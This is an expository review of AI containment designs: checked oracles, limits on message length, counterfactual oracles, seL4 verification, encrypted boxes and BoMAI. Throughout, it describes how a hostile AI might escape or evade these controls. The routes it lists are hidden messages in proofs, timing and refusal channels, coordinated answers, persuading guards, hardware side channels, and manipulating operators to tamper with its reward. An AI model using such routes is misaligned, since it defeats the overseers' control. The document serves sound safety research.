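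A mathematical proof gives the AI more room to hide a message, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI could encode the message in its choice among them. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a remedy in which the AI sends its proof to a simple checking program, which outputs one bit indicating whether the proof is valid and then discards the proof. The same approach works for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" when given the right evidence, called a certificate.

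Sometimes people need the certificate itself, for example when it is a design they want to use. They can then ask for the shortest valid certificate, with ties broken alphabetically, so that only one certificate qualifies. But the checker must also confirm that no other valid certificate ranks ahead of it, and the AI can't prove this by showing an example.

Interactive proofs help here because they let a weak but honest verifier question a powerful and untrustworthy prover. The verifier can detect false claims by making random choices that the prover cannot see. In a standard example, two balls look identical to a colour-blind verifier, and the prover claims that they differ in colour. The verifier hides them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing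 right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

Computer scientists have shown that this kind of questioning can verify the solution to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In principle, keepers could therefore extract the certificate one bit at a time. They would ask whether there is a certificate shorter than 1,000 bits, then whether one of the shortest begins with a 0, and so on. The AI would have to prove every answer.

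The AI could still affect people by refusing to answer or by choosing when to answer. Timing is easy to fix, because the container can hold every answer until a deadline and treat anything later as a refusal. Refusal is harder to fix, because nobody can tell whether the AI is unable or unwilling to solve a problem. Over twenty questions, its pattern of answers and refusals could carry up to 20 bits of information, which it might use to steer its keepers towards a particular line of research. "Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI" calls this potentially fatal to the plan. It suggests committing to a sequence of questions in advance, or running several AIs on problems of different difficulty to detect whether one is holding back. Neither fully solves the problem, because researchers usually choose each question after seeing the last answer, and they may misjudge how difficult a problem is.

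### How much value cheap checking leaves

Cheap checks exist for only some of the things people would want from a superhuman AI.

| Request | How people can check the answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing about the answer itself |
| A proof of a given theorem | Run a proof checker | Whether the theorem expresses what people meant |
| A program that meets a formal specification | Check a proof that it does | Anything the specification leaves out |
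| A new drug | Laboratory tests and years of trials | Rare or delayed harms, and harms nobody thought of |
| An economic policy | Try it and watch | What would have happened without it |

*Relevant limited AI* considers an oracle that only reports whether a theorem is provable in standard set theory. It accepts that people might be able to contain such a system, but objects that nobody has yet stated a plan for saving the world with a superhuman ability to detect provable theorems. Researchers rarely know in advance exactly which statement they need to prove, and finding the right one is often most of the work.

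People who apply this very demanding test of usefulness are looking for a *pivotal act*, something drastic enough to end the danger posed by everyone else's AI. "Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI" predicts that a checked oracle could prove theorems, design hardware and software to a specification, and find security flaws, and that these abilities would be extremely useful but not pivotal by themselves. Designing molecular machines would be pivotal, but only if someone could first describe mathematically what the machines should do, and nobody knows how much of the work would go into that description.

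Answers that are easy to check could be very valuable to mathematicians, chip designers, and anyone who needs software that provably meets its specification. But they don't include most of what people hope for from a superintelligence. For example, a chemist can specify how tightly a drug should bind to a protein, but nobody can write a complete formal description of a drug that doesn't hurt people.

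Expensive checks, such as drug trials, are also possible. People already take drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they are safe enough. Trials are good at catching accidental harm, but they would be much less reassuring if an AI had designed the drug to pass every trial and cause harm twenty years later.

In "Risks and mitigation strategies", Armstrong proposes that keepers ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time, and then check a random selection of the AI's answers. They should make the selection after the AI has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the answers they will check. If they check a thousand and find nothing wrong, he thinks they would have a pretty good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness, however many questions they had asked.

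They would have a good estimate of how *often* it gives bad answers. If they checked a thousand answers chosen at random and found no bad ones, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 0.3 per cent. But a rate just under that would still mean nearly 3,000 bad answers in a million. If exactly one answer in the million were a trap, a random sample of a thousand would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. The method also limits the AI to questions people could eventually answer themselves, so all it can do is save them time.

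### A limit on short messages

Keepers who can't check an AI's answer can still limit its length. A simple calculation gives an upper bound on the danger from a short message, and the bound holds however intelligent the AI is.

Suppose that the AI may send exactly *k* bits, so there are 2ᵏ possible messages. Let *d*(*m*) be the chance of disaster if the keepers receive message *m*. If they received a message chosen by coin flips, the chance of disaster, *q*, would be the average over all the messages:

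*q* = [sum of *d*(*m*) over all *m*] / 2ᵏ.

The sum is therefore 2ᵏ*q*. None of its terms is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. Even if the AI picks the worst possible message, then,

P(disaster) ≤ 2ᵏ*q*.

With *k* = 10 and *q* = one in a billion, there are 1,024 messages, and a hostile AI has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With 20 bits, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. With 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary computer text, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless, because no probability can be higher than 1. With 1,000 bits, it is about 10²⁹².

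The limit holds whatever the AI knows. Even if it knows who will read the message and how tired they are, the same reasoning applies to each situation separately, and so to the average over all situations. Nobody can tighten the limit without knowing more about the messages, because all the danger might lie in one message that would almost never be picked at random but that a hostile AI would choose.

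The calculation also shows that usefulness and danger need not rise together. If a random message would do some great good with probability *r*, the AI's choice can do it with probability at most 2ᵏ*r*. The same factor of 2ᵏ limits how much a malicious choice can raise the probability of disaster, but the two starting probabilities can be very different. Imagine 1,024 compounds that chemists have already made and tested for safety, one of which cures a disease. A random choice finds the cure about once in a thousand tries, while a cooperative AI that can recognise the cure finds it every time. If a random compound from the list has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, a hostile AI can raise that chance only to about one in a million.

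In practice, the keepers have to supply a list from which they would be willing to choose at random. This is reasonable for tested compounds but would be absurd for military strategies, since *q* might already be large before the AI influenced the choice. People must also come up with the options themselves, so they never get an idea that was not on their list.

The limit rests on two strong assumptions:

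- The content of the message is the only channel. If the AI can also choose among 1,024 distinguishable moments at which to reply, it has another ten bits, and the limit rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. The option of staying silent counts as an extra message.
- The keepers know *q*. They can't measure a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster by experiment, so they have to argue for it from what the options are and what people would do with them. They must also imagine readers who believe that the AI wrote the random message, because people who knew it came from coin flips would ignore it.

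A long message fails because of the second assumption. For a 1,000-bit message, the keepers could get the limit down to one in a million only if they knew that *q* was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. It might be that small, since nearly all random strings are gibberish, but no evidence could establish this with anywhere near that precision.

A limit on the length of each answer quickly becomes ineffective if the AI can coordinate its answers to repeated questions. Three ten-bit answers, for example, can carry one 30-bit message. Resetting the AI after each answer makes coordination harder but does not necessarily prevent it.

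### Oracles with few permitted answers

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined many ways of restricting an oracle in their 2012 article, and the related "Risks and mitigation strategies" summarises them. The oracle's keepers would enclose it physically and might let it answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". They could reset it after each run to prevent certain long-term plans, or run it inside several layers of simulated computers. They could also ask several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie would work only if all of them happened to tell the same one.

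Comparing the answers of several oracles may not expose a lie, because oracles that predict one another well might agree on one without communicating. Comparison also helps less when a question has many acceptable answers. Resetting an oracle does not stop it from pushing people in a chosen direction with a single answer. Armstrong found the exercise "generally discouraging", but still thought an oracle was safer than an AI that acts freely. One of his reasons was that people with opposed values could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, whereas each of them would want a free AI to share their own values.

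That agreement is useful, but it covers only the oracle's accuracy and confinement. To act on an answer, people also need to know which of its side effects matter, and that again depends on their values. In *Re: Passive AI*, an early mailing-list post, Bostrom argued that a wise user could start with questions that would make later steps safer. An unwise user might ask dangerous questions, but would presumably have built an unsafe AI anyway. This is a good reason to prefer oracles if their answers are honest. If they are not, the safety advice is as suspect as the oracle's other answers, and people would need some way to check it.

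Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, makes the short-answer design more exact. He assumes that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to get out, and knows an argument that would make its user, again called Alice, release it. To avoid modeling persuasion, he replaces the argument with a secret key. An eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees, and the AI wins if Eve learns the key. The AI can't win if its answer is too short to contain the key.

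In his low-bandwidth design, Alice gives the AI a list of permitted answers and rewards it according to how its choice turns out. For example, she might have a thousand research projects and want to know which is most likely to succeed. Alice funds the project the AI chooses and another drawn at random from the list, and rewards the AI if its choice does better. She does not have to define "better" beforehand, because a capable AI can predict how she will judge. Choosing one project from a thousand takes just under ten bits.

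The main weakness is that nobody knows how long a dangerous message has to be. Armstrong notes that it could be very short if the container is badly built, or very long if the AI has to convince a large group of sceptics who each have a veto. The AI's answer may also bring about the result it predicts. For example, if it names the company whose shares will do best, investors may rush to buy them. Armstrong thinks the worst questions are those that let the AI make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

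Using several AIs creates a further problem, which he illustrates with a puzzle. The key is six bits long, and Alice faces a hundred numbered doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the rest. An AI that can name any of the hundred doors can send six bits, since 2⁶ is 64. To prevent this, she asks one AI for the first digit of the right door and another for the second. Each AI can then send only three bits, because it has only ten digits to choose from. But Alice can't test either digit until she has both, and by then Eve may have all six bits. The two AIs don't need to communicate, because each can predict that the other will send its half of the key.

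Armstrong's solution is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next. Suppose there were only ten doors, each leading to ten more, and a sign behind the correct first door. Alice could then confirm the first answer and finish with that AI before asking about the second door. The design therefore works best for tasks that break into small steps that people can verify separately.

Treating persuasion as a key also assumes that an argument either works completely or fails. Armstrong stipulates that Eve must be almost certain of the key, so a good guess would not help her. Yet with five of the six bits, she would still have an even chance of guessing the last. An incomplete argument may also persuade some people, so a list slightly too short for the whole argument could still be dangerous.

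### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

An AI that earns rewards for accurate predictions has an incentive to make its predictions come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording may well choose an answer that becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail could cause its customers to withdraw their money.

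Armstrong's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes this incentive by rewarding the AI only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. Alice asks for a number that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The AI makes a prediction, *o*.
3. A random device occasionally erases the prediction before anyone sees it.
4. If the device does not erase it, the AI immediately gets a reward of zero and its task ends. Alice then reads the prediction.
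5. If the device does erase it, an automatic system waits for the true figure, *f*, and rewards the AI for accuracy.

The reward is *I* × *S*(*f*, *o*), where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The score *S* might be −(*f* − *o*)², in which case the AI maximises its expected score by predicting the average of *f*. Because the AI is rewarded only after an erasure, that average covers only futures in which nobody has seen its answer. The AI gains nothing by influencing Alice, because its reward is already fixed at zero when she reads the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a causal diagram. The state of the actual world does not affect the AI's reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence that state.

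Armstrong tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people could see a prediction, the company made 70 per cent of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 7.8. Training the network only on erased predictions steadily reduced its error in predicting profits when no one saw the prediction, but its error on published predictions never fell below a certain level.

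The counterfactual oracle's design allows this remaining error so that the oracle has no reason to manipulate anyone. A network rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that number would raise the company's profit to exactly 10.5. (Armstrong writes that no published prediction could be correct here unless the profit were zero, but this is true only of predictions of what the profit would have been without publication.)

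This suits warnings very well. If asked about epidemics, the oracle would describe what would happen if nobody heard its warning, and people could then act to prevent it. It suits advice much less well, since the oracle cannot directly predict the results of following its own answer. Armstrong also requires a question precise enough for an automatic system to score, which rules out "Is this a good constitution?". After an erasure, Alice must wait for the result instead of asking again, because if she asked again, the AI would be predicting a world in which she soon got her answer anyway. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, an AI that has to learn from experience learns from only that one question in a hundred. "Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems" proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning.

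A more basic limitation of the counterfactual design as containment is that it doesn't restrict how much the AI may write, so it is safe only if the AI's sole aim is to earn its reward on the current task. An AI with some other aim could put the dangerous argument in its answer and accept a reward of zero. The low-bandwidth design partly defends against such an AI, since the list stays short whatever the AI wants, but it also relies on limited motives to stop the AI from sending the key in instalments. Both designs are therefore partly attempts to give the AI acceptable aims.

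### Byrnes on safety without alignment

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI that would resemble a human brain, thinks that other ways of avoiding alignment run into similar trouble. He is quite optimistic that people could build a leakproof container if they really tried, and mentions encryption as another way to do it. But his example of a perfectly safe project ends with burning the box unopened and launching the ashes into the sun, and nobody would pay for that. If people instead read the AI's blueprints and follow the ones that look good, the AI can influence the world outside the box through their actions.

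He considers three other approaches:

- Keepers could hide the existence of humans from the AI, for instance by teaching it only mathematics. Byrnes doubts that they could prevent every hint, since an AI that examined its own workings might guess that somebody had built it. He also doubts that a pure mathematician would be useful enough.
- They could restrict the AI to actions with little impact. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that no definition of impact can be independent of human values, rule out every catastrophe, and still let the AI do something useful. Byrnes can see this working only if the AI *wants* to keep its impact low, which makes it a form of alignment.
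- They could build a tool with no goals of its own. Byrnes expects this to help with safety, but does not think that such a system could invent things as well as an AI that pursues goals.

He concludes that these options are either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building AGI. He considers alignment almost, but not strictly, necessary for safety. He also strongly supports better sandboxes, because a new AGI that learns from scratch would go through a period when nobody could predict its motives.

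Much of his case depends on competition. The mathematician and the tool would both be harmless enough, but he rejects them because some other group will eventually build a dangerous AGI, and neither would help deal with it. A contained AI must therefore be very useful to meet his standard. If governments could stop the other group by some other means, a contained AI that only proved theorems or chose among tested compounds might be well worth having.

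## Containers that rest on proof, encryption or incentives

Several researchers have designed containers that do not require anyone to outwit the AI. Some designs rely on mathematical proof, because even a superhuman AI cannot make a false statement true. Others encrypt everything the AI computes, so that its activity looks like noise from outside. A third group sets the AI's rewards so that it gains nothing by affecting the outside world.

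Some of these designs work only in a mathematical model. Engineers could build others, but those may be too slow or too restrictive for anyone to want to keep an AI in them.

### What no intelligence can do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGI, because no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check. One checker for the Metamath proof language is only 300 lines long, and its running time is proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and prove it safe, as long as they controlled the checker and decided what "safe" meant.

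A program that comes with such a proof is called *proof-carrying code*, an idea George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro want to combine it with hardware that runs only programs of this kind. Rice's theorem allows this sort of cautious gate.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put proof-checking locks on many devices rather than rely on one container. In their example, terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Locks on every device along the way would keep the chips from running the program, the DNA synthesiser from making the virus and the drones from flying. The two would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories. These locks don't depend on a small group of guards, whom both men expect an AGI to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail.

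Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI may well find. This is right in theory for a precisely described finite machine, but the only proof may be a search through more states than anyone could list. If a container's keepers haven't found a proof, they have no guarantee that it is safe, but they can't conclude that it has a flaw.

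The most ambitious part of the plan is to verify the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks are too messy for this, so they want other AI systems to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned its method into a Python program, and a proof showed that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example, and addition is far simpler than superhuman engineering. Containment doesn't need this step, because keepers can verify the software that confines the AI without verifying the AI itself.

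### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known example of verified confinement is seL4, a small operating system kernel that separates the programs running on it. In 2009 its developers proved that its C code does what its specification requires. According to the seL4 project's website, they later proved that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved that the specification implies strong security properties. The proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

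The result closest to containment is about information flow. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* describes a proof that covers the kernel's actual 8,830 lines of C. Its central idea is *noninterference*, which means that nothing one program does makes any difference to what another program can observe. Write *s* ~ *t* if an outsider can't tell state *s* of the machine from state *t*. In simplified form, the proof shows that

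if *s* ~ *t*, then next(*s*) ~ next(*t*).

If two states look the same to the outsider, they still look the same after the next step, and therefore after any number of steps. This holds whatever the hidden program does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour and undecidability is not an obstacle. The version proved for seL4 also lets keepers allow messages to pass from an AI to a checking program, and from the checking program to the outside, while forbidding any direct route from the AI to the outside.

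What remains is a list of assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out unusually frankly:

- About 340 lines of low-level assembly code (for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. People have reviewed the assembly code carefully by hand.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved.
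- The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers say they know this is false, so their conclusion about secrets holds only for the channels in the model.

The assumption about hardware is more demanding than it sounds, because software can sometimes cause hardware faults. On some memory chips, a program that reads the same rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it isn't allowed to access, even if the kernel's code has been proved correct.

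The main channel missing from the model is time. Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. If one program fills a cache, the next runs slightly slower and can measure the difference, much as in Lampson's example of a covert channel. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an attempt to extend the proofs to such leaks. The kernel can give each program its own part of some caches. It has to wipe the others before switching programs and then, as in Lampson's masking, wait until the longest time the switch could take has passed, so that the delay reveals nothing.

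Researchers found that the method works if the hardware supports it, but all the x86 and ARM processors they tested lacked instructions for wiping some of their internal state, and some leaks could not be closed. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have developed a processor design with the missing features, but the proof for seL4 was still unfinished in July 2026. Sison also reports that what developers would expect from reading seL4's manual "is not quite yet what's been proved". Someone who relied on the manual to build a container could therefore be depending on a property that nobody had verified.

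Still, seL4 runs on ordinary processors, and companies have sold products based on it. It shows that engineers can build a container whose software provably blocks a defined set of leaks, whatever program is inside. Its usefulness for holding a very capable AI is much less certain. Today's large AI systems run on many processors at once, with accelerator chips and network cards that access memory directly, so keepers would also have to verify the drivers for all those devices. They could avoid this problem by running the AI on one simple machine, but only if an AI capable enough to need containment could run on it.

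### Proofs about a model of the world

Even a careful proof applies only to a description of the world. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this undermines the larger hopes for proof in AI safety. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules for a prover to start from. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very hard to obtain models and starting data accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world. He writes that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

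Harm is especially hard to describe formally. Tegmark and Omohundro want biochemical-design AIs to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans, but such a proof would need a complete formal description of what makes a drug harmless, which nobody can write.

Defenders of verification reply that its rarity so far is weak evidence about the future, because people will soon face far stronger adversaries and have far better tools for mathematics. This may well answer doubts about how hard proofs are to find, but it doesn't answer Dickson's point about models, since a faster prover still needs true premises. Tegmark and Omohundro address that point more directly. They propose calculating how far a model can differ from the physical device and using the result to derive limits on the device's behaviour, but they list this as an open problem. They also want sensors that detect every physically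 possible attack and erase the secret keys when one occurs, and they admit that nobody has yet worked this out formally either.

A more modest reply is that a container doesn't need a definition of harm. "No data passes from this part of memory to that part" is a statement about a machine that people designed partly so that they could describe it. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a proof that a drug is safe than against a proof that two programs can't communicate. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it among the methods people try, but thinks many papers on it substantially over-claim.

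In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy suspects that nobody could prove a very complex system safe even if it was safe. He also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The AI's complexity doesn't affect the seL4 proofs, though, because they are about the kernel. The worry about physics is no stronger for seL4 than for any other container.

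### Computing on encrypted data

Encryption offers a way to deal with channels that nobody has listed. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a *fully homomorphic* encryption scheme, which lets a worker compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read either the data or the result.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose the secret key is 101. Encrypting a bit (a 0 or a 1) means adding it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. For example, 714 = 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 is an encryption of 1, and 509 = 5 × 101 + 4 + 0 is an encryption of 0. Decrypting a number means dividing it by 101. An odd remainder means the bit is 1, and an even remainder means it is 0.

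A worker who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply the encrypted numbers. The sum, 1,223, leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by the key, which is odd and so decrypts to 1, the sum of the two bits. The product, 363,426, leaves a remainder of 28, which is even and so decrypts to 0, their product. Adding and multiplying bits is enough to carry out any computation a digital circuit can do.

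But the remainders grow. Multiplying the product by 714 again should give 0, since 0 × 1 = 0. The remainders 28 and 7 multiply to 196, which is larger than the key, so the final remainder is 95, an odd number, and the answer comes out wrong. Gentry found a way to refresh an encrypted number before this happens. The worker runs the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key, and gets a new encryption of the same bit with a smaller error. Computations can then be as long as anyone likes, although the refreshing is expensive. (Real schemes also use vastly larger numbers, because anyone could guess a key of 101.)

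The worker also can't see which way a program branches. If a hidden bit *c* decides between the results *x* and *y*, the worker computes both and then

*cx* + (1 − *c*)*y*,

which equals *x* if *c* is 1 and *y* if *c* is 0. The machine therefore does the same operations in the same order whatever the hidden data are. It also has to run for a number of steps fixed in advance, since it can't tell whether the hidden program has finished.

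### Christiano's encrypted box

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw that the hidden program could be an AI. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagines that researchers know how to build a dangerous, self-improving AI and have an automatic test for whether a given AI is friendly, but can't yet build a friendly one. They want the dangerous AI to design it for them. His scheme works like this:

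1. The keepers create a pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a secret one for decrypting, and isolate the secret key.
2. They encrypt the AI's code, together with any data about the world it may need.
3. A computer runs the encrypted AI for a fixed time. The AI can write to an output channel, which is also encrypted.
4. The keepers destroy the AI and keep its encrypted output.
5. They run the test on the output, still in encrypted form, and decrypt a single bit that tells them whether the output passed.
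6. If it failed, they do nothing more. If it passed, they run the friendly AI in encrypted form and decrypt only what it produces.

The friendliness test is the most doubtful part, and the box doesn't depend on it. Christiano points out that keepers could use the same method for any problem with a single, verifiable answer, and would see the answer only if it passed the check.

The guarantee against other leaks is remarkably broad. Suppose that *D* is any practical test that someone could apply to everything the computer gives off while running, including its heat, radio waves, power use and timing. If the encryption is sound, then

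|P(*D* reports "AI" when the AI is inside) − P(*D* reports "AI" when a harmless program is inside)| ≤ δ,

where δ is too small to matter. A test that did better would break the encryption, because it would distinguish two encrypted programs without the key. So the keepers don't have to list the covert channels. A leak that carried useful information about the AI's thoughts, through any channel at all, would be a way of breaking the code.

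The same reasoning covers many hardware flaws. If a pattern of memory use can corrupt a chip, the AI can't choose to produce that pattern, because the machine's operations look no different from those of a harmless program run in its place. The keepers can also give the AI any data they like, because the containment doesn't depend on keeping it ignorant.

### What still gets out

An encrypted box doesn't stop the AI from influencing people through the output they decrypt. Christiano told critics that the weak point was the test rather than the quarantine. A test that accepts many answers lets the AI choose among them, and a single wrong approval might let a hostile AI through. In a follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, he treats this as a separate problem about a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter.

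Yudkowsky doubted that the original plan would ever be useful. He thought it very unlikely that people could prove the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. The proofs he had in mind would preserve the good intentions of an AI's programmers as it rewrote itself, but would not create good intentions that were missing. Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the plan depended on whether anyone could state friendliness in a formal language. He conceded that this might be just as hard as the original problem. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a friendliness test, but it doesn't apply to a request for the factors of a number.

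Commenters also looked for ways the AI could influence people without sending anything. One noted that it might create humanlike minds inside the box, which would die if the keepers turned it off. The AI couldn't show the keepers these minds or negotiate, but the keepers would know it could create them, and might be swayed if they concluded that it probably had. Another suggested that the AI might refuse to answer in the hope that the keepers would try again with a similar AI and more computing power. Encryption can't prevent this kind of influence, because it comes from what people already know about the AI's design.

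The secret key is another weakness. Somebody has to use it to decrypt the answer, and that computation is not hidden. Christiano warns that it could leak traces of the key as radiation, which a powerful enough AI might recover from detailed sensor data. He suggests using a quantum computer for that step, or finding a way to shred the key. One commenter also observed that a curious keyholder might decrypt a rejected answer, which would make the test useless.

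*FHE can't save us*, a critical post about encrypted boxes, proposes dividing the key among several parties so that decryption needs the agreement of, for example, three out of five. This also addresses the post's concern about power, since whoever holds the only key to a superintelligence decides alone when to use it. But it brings back the problem of guards who could be persuaded by the same argument, although the encrypted AI can't talk to the key holders until they have decrypted something.

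### Whether the encryption would hold

The inequality depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Sceptics point out that codes usually get broken eventually, and that a superintelligence would be very good at breaking them. By July 2026 cryptographers were discussing how good ordinary AI systems might become at codebreaking. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Matthew Green considers the timing fortunate, because cryptographers are already choosing new methods and stronger attacks would show which ones deserve trust. He makes exceptions for the possibilities that AI defeats all the hard problems or that we live in "Minicrypt". Minicrypt is a hypothetical world in which public-key encryption is impossible, and an encrypted box would be impossible there too.

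An AI that discovers how to break the encryption from inside is less of a threat to this scheme because it still has to get the discovery out. Something outside would have to read the encrypted traffic and act on it, just as a covert channel needs a receiver. The danger is greater if other powerful AI systems are already running uncontained, or if the encryption is weak enough for an accidental effect of the machine to reveal what is inside.

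Other designs avoid the assumption. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, a post from July 2026, recommends *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers share the work and none can see the data. To hide a bit *b* among three machines, for example, the keepers give two of them random bits *r*₁ and *r*₂ and give the third *b* + *r*₁ + *r*₂, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Any two of these shares look like coin flips, however much computing power an observer has. According to the post, the method is also far faster than homomorphic encryption.

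Splitting each bit into three shares on separate machines replaces a mathematical assumption with the assumption that the shares stay apart. The three shares together reveal the bit, so the machines and their operators must not combine them. An instrument that picked up radiation from all three machines might do so. A 2023 plan, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, relies on quantum computers instead, so engineers would need large and reliable ones before they could try it.

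### The price of an encrypted box

*FHE can't save us* estimates that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computation a task needs by between 1,000 and 1,000,000. A one-hour task would take between about six weeks and 114 years. The author thinks that even under very optimistic assumptions, special chips would only reduce the factor to between 10 and 100. The author argues that no company would willingly pay even ten times as much to train a leading model, so nobody will adopt the method in time.

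These figures are rough. The post also reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally, which would be billions of times slower. In its formula, the computation required doubles with every extra step in a sequence, whereas Gentry's refreshing is meant to keep the computation per step constant. The general conclusion still holds, because even a thousandfold overhead would rule out most commercial uses.

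The post, however, is mainly about encrypting an AI's *training*, whereas Christiano's scheme requires the keepers to encrypt only the finished AI while it works on a problem. Running a model once takes far less computation than training it. But an AI that becomes dangerous during training would already have been running unencrypted, so the keepers would have to be confident that it was harmless until they encrypted it.

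The slowdown from encryption might also matter less for a strongly superhuman AI than for today's models. A mind like Vinge's fast prisoner, which thinks a million times faster than people, would still think at about human speed after a millionfold slowdown. One good answer from it might be worth years of waiting. Christiano's box works in a mathematical model if the encryption holds, and engineers can already run small encrypted programs, but a useful box for a large AI is still a long way off. The slowdown would be tolerable mainly for questions whose answers are easy to check.

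### An agent with nothing to gain outside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) tries to remove an AI's incentive to escape, rather than make escape impossible. The paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a reinforcement learner, meaning an agent that learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The usual fear is that such an agent would seize control of its own reward, and of anyone who might interfere.

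BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints short texts on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of zero for every remaining step before the door opens.

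BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over. By then, all the rewards it is maximizing are fixed, so even a workable plan to gain power outside would earn it no reward. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle uses a similar idea, but it needs questions whose answers an automatic system can score. A person can judge BoMAI's answers, so it could work on a research proposal or an argument.

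However, the agent acts on what it believes about its rewards, and it has to learn what they are from experience. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that is unsure whether its reward is the number the operator enters or the number stored in the computer's memory. If it's the stored number, the agent might gain by tricking the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts a process that later changes the memory. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen, so it can't tell from experience which is right.

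The solution is to make the agent start out biased towards the safe belief. It considers a huge collection of possible models of the world, each of which is a program that predicts observations and rewards. A model may use unlimited memory to work out what happens between episodes, but only a fixed number of cells, ℓ, during an episode. The agent gives each model an initial weight proportional to

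βˡ, where *l* = ℓ and β is between 0 and 1.

If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten more memory cells than another starts with one ten-billionth of the other's weight, other things being equal. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world during the episode. A model in which only events in the room affect the reward can leave the outside world frozen until the door opens, so it should need less memory.

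Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent causes during the episode. Their main safety theorem is that

P(from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model) → 1 as β → 0.

A severe enough penalty on memory brings the probability that the agent will eventually stop seeing any benefit in outside power as close to 1 as desired. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns, and they expect it to do far better.

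### What the theorem needs

Both results assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers. To satisfy this assumption, the agent must simulate an enormous range of possible worlds in full, so no real computer could run it. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as wildly intractable and hope that later researchers can apply its design to practical systems.

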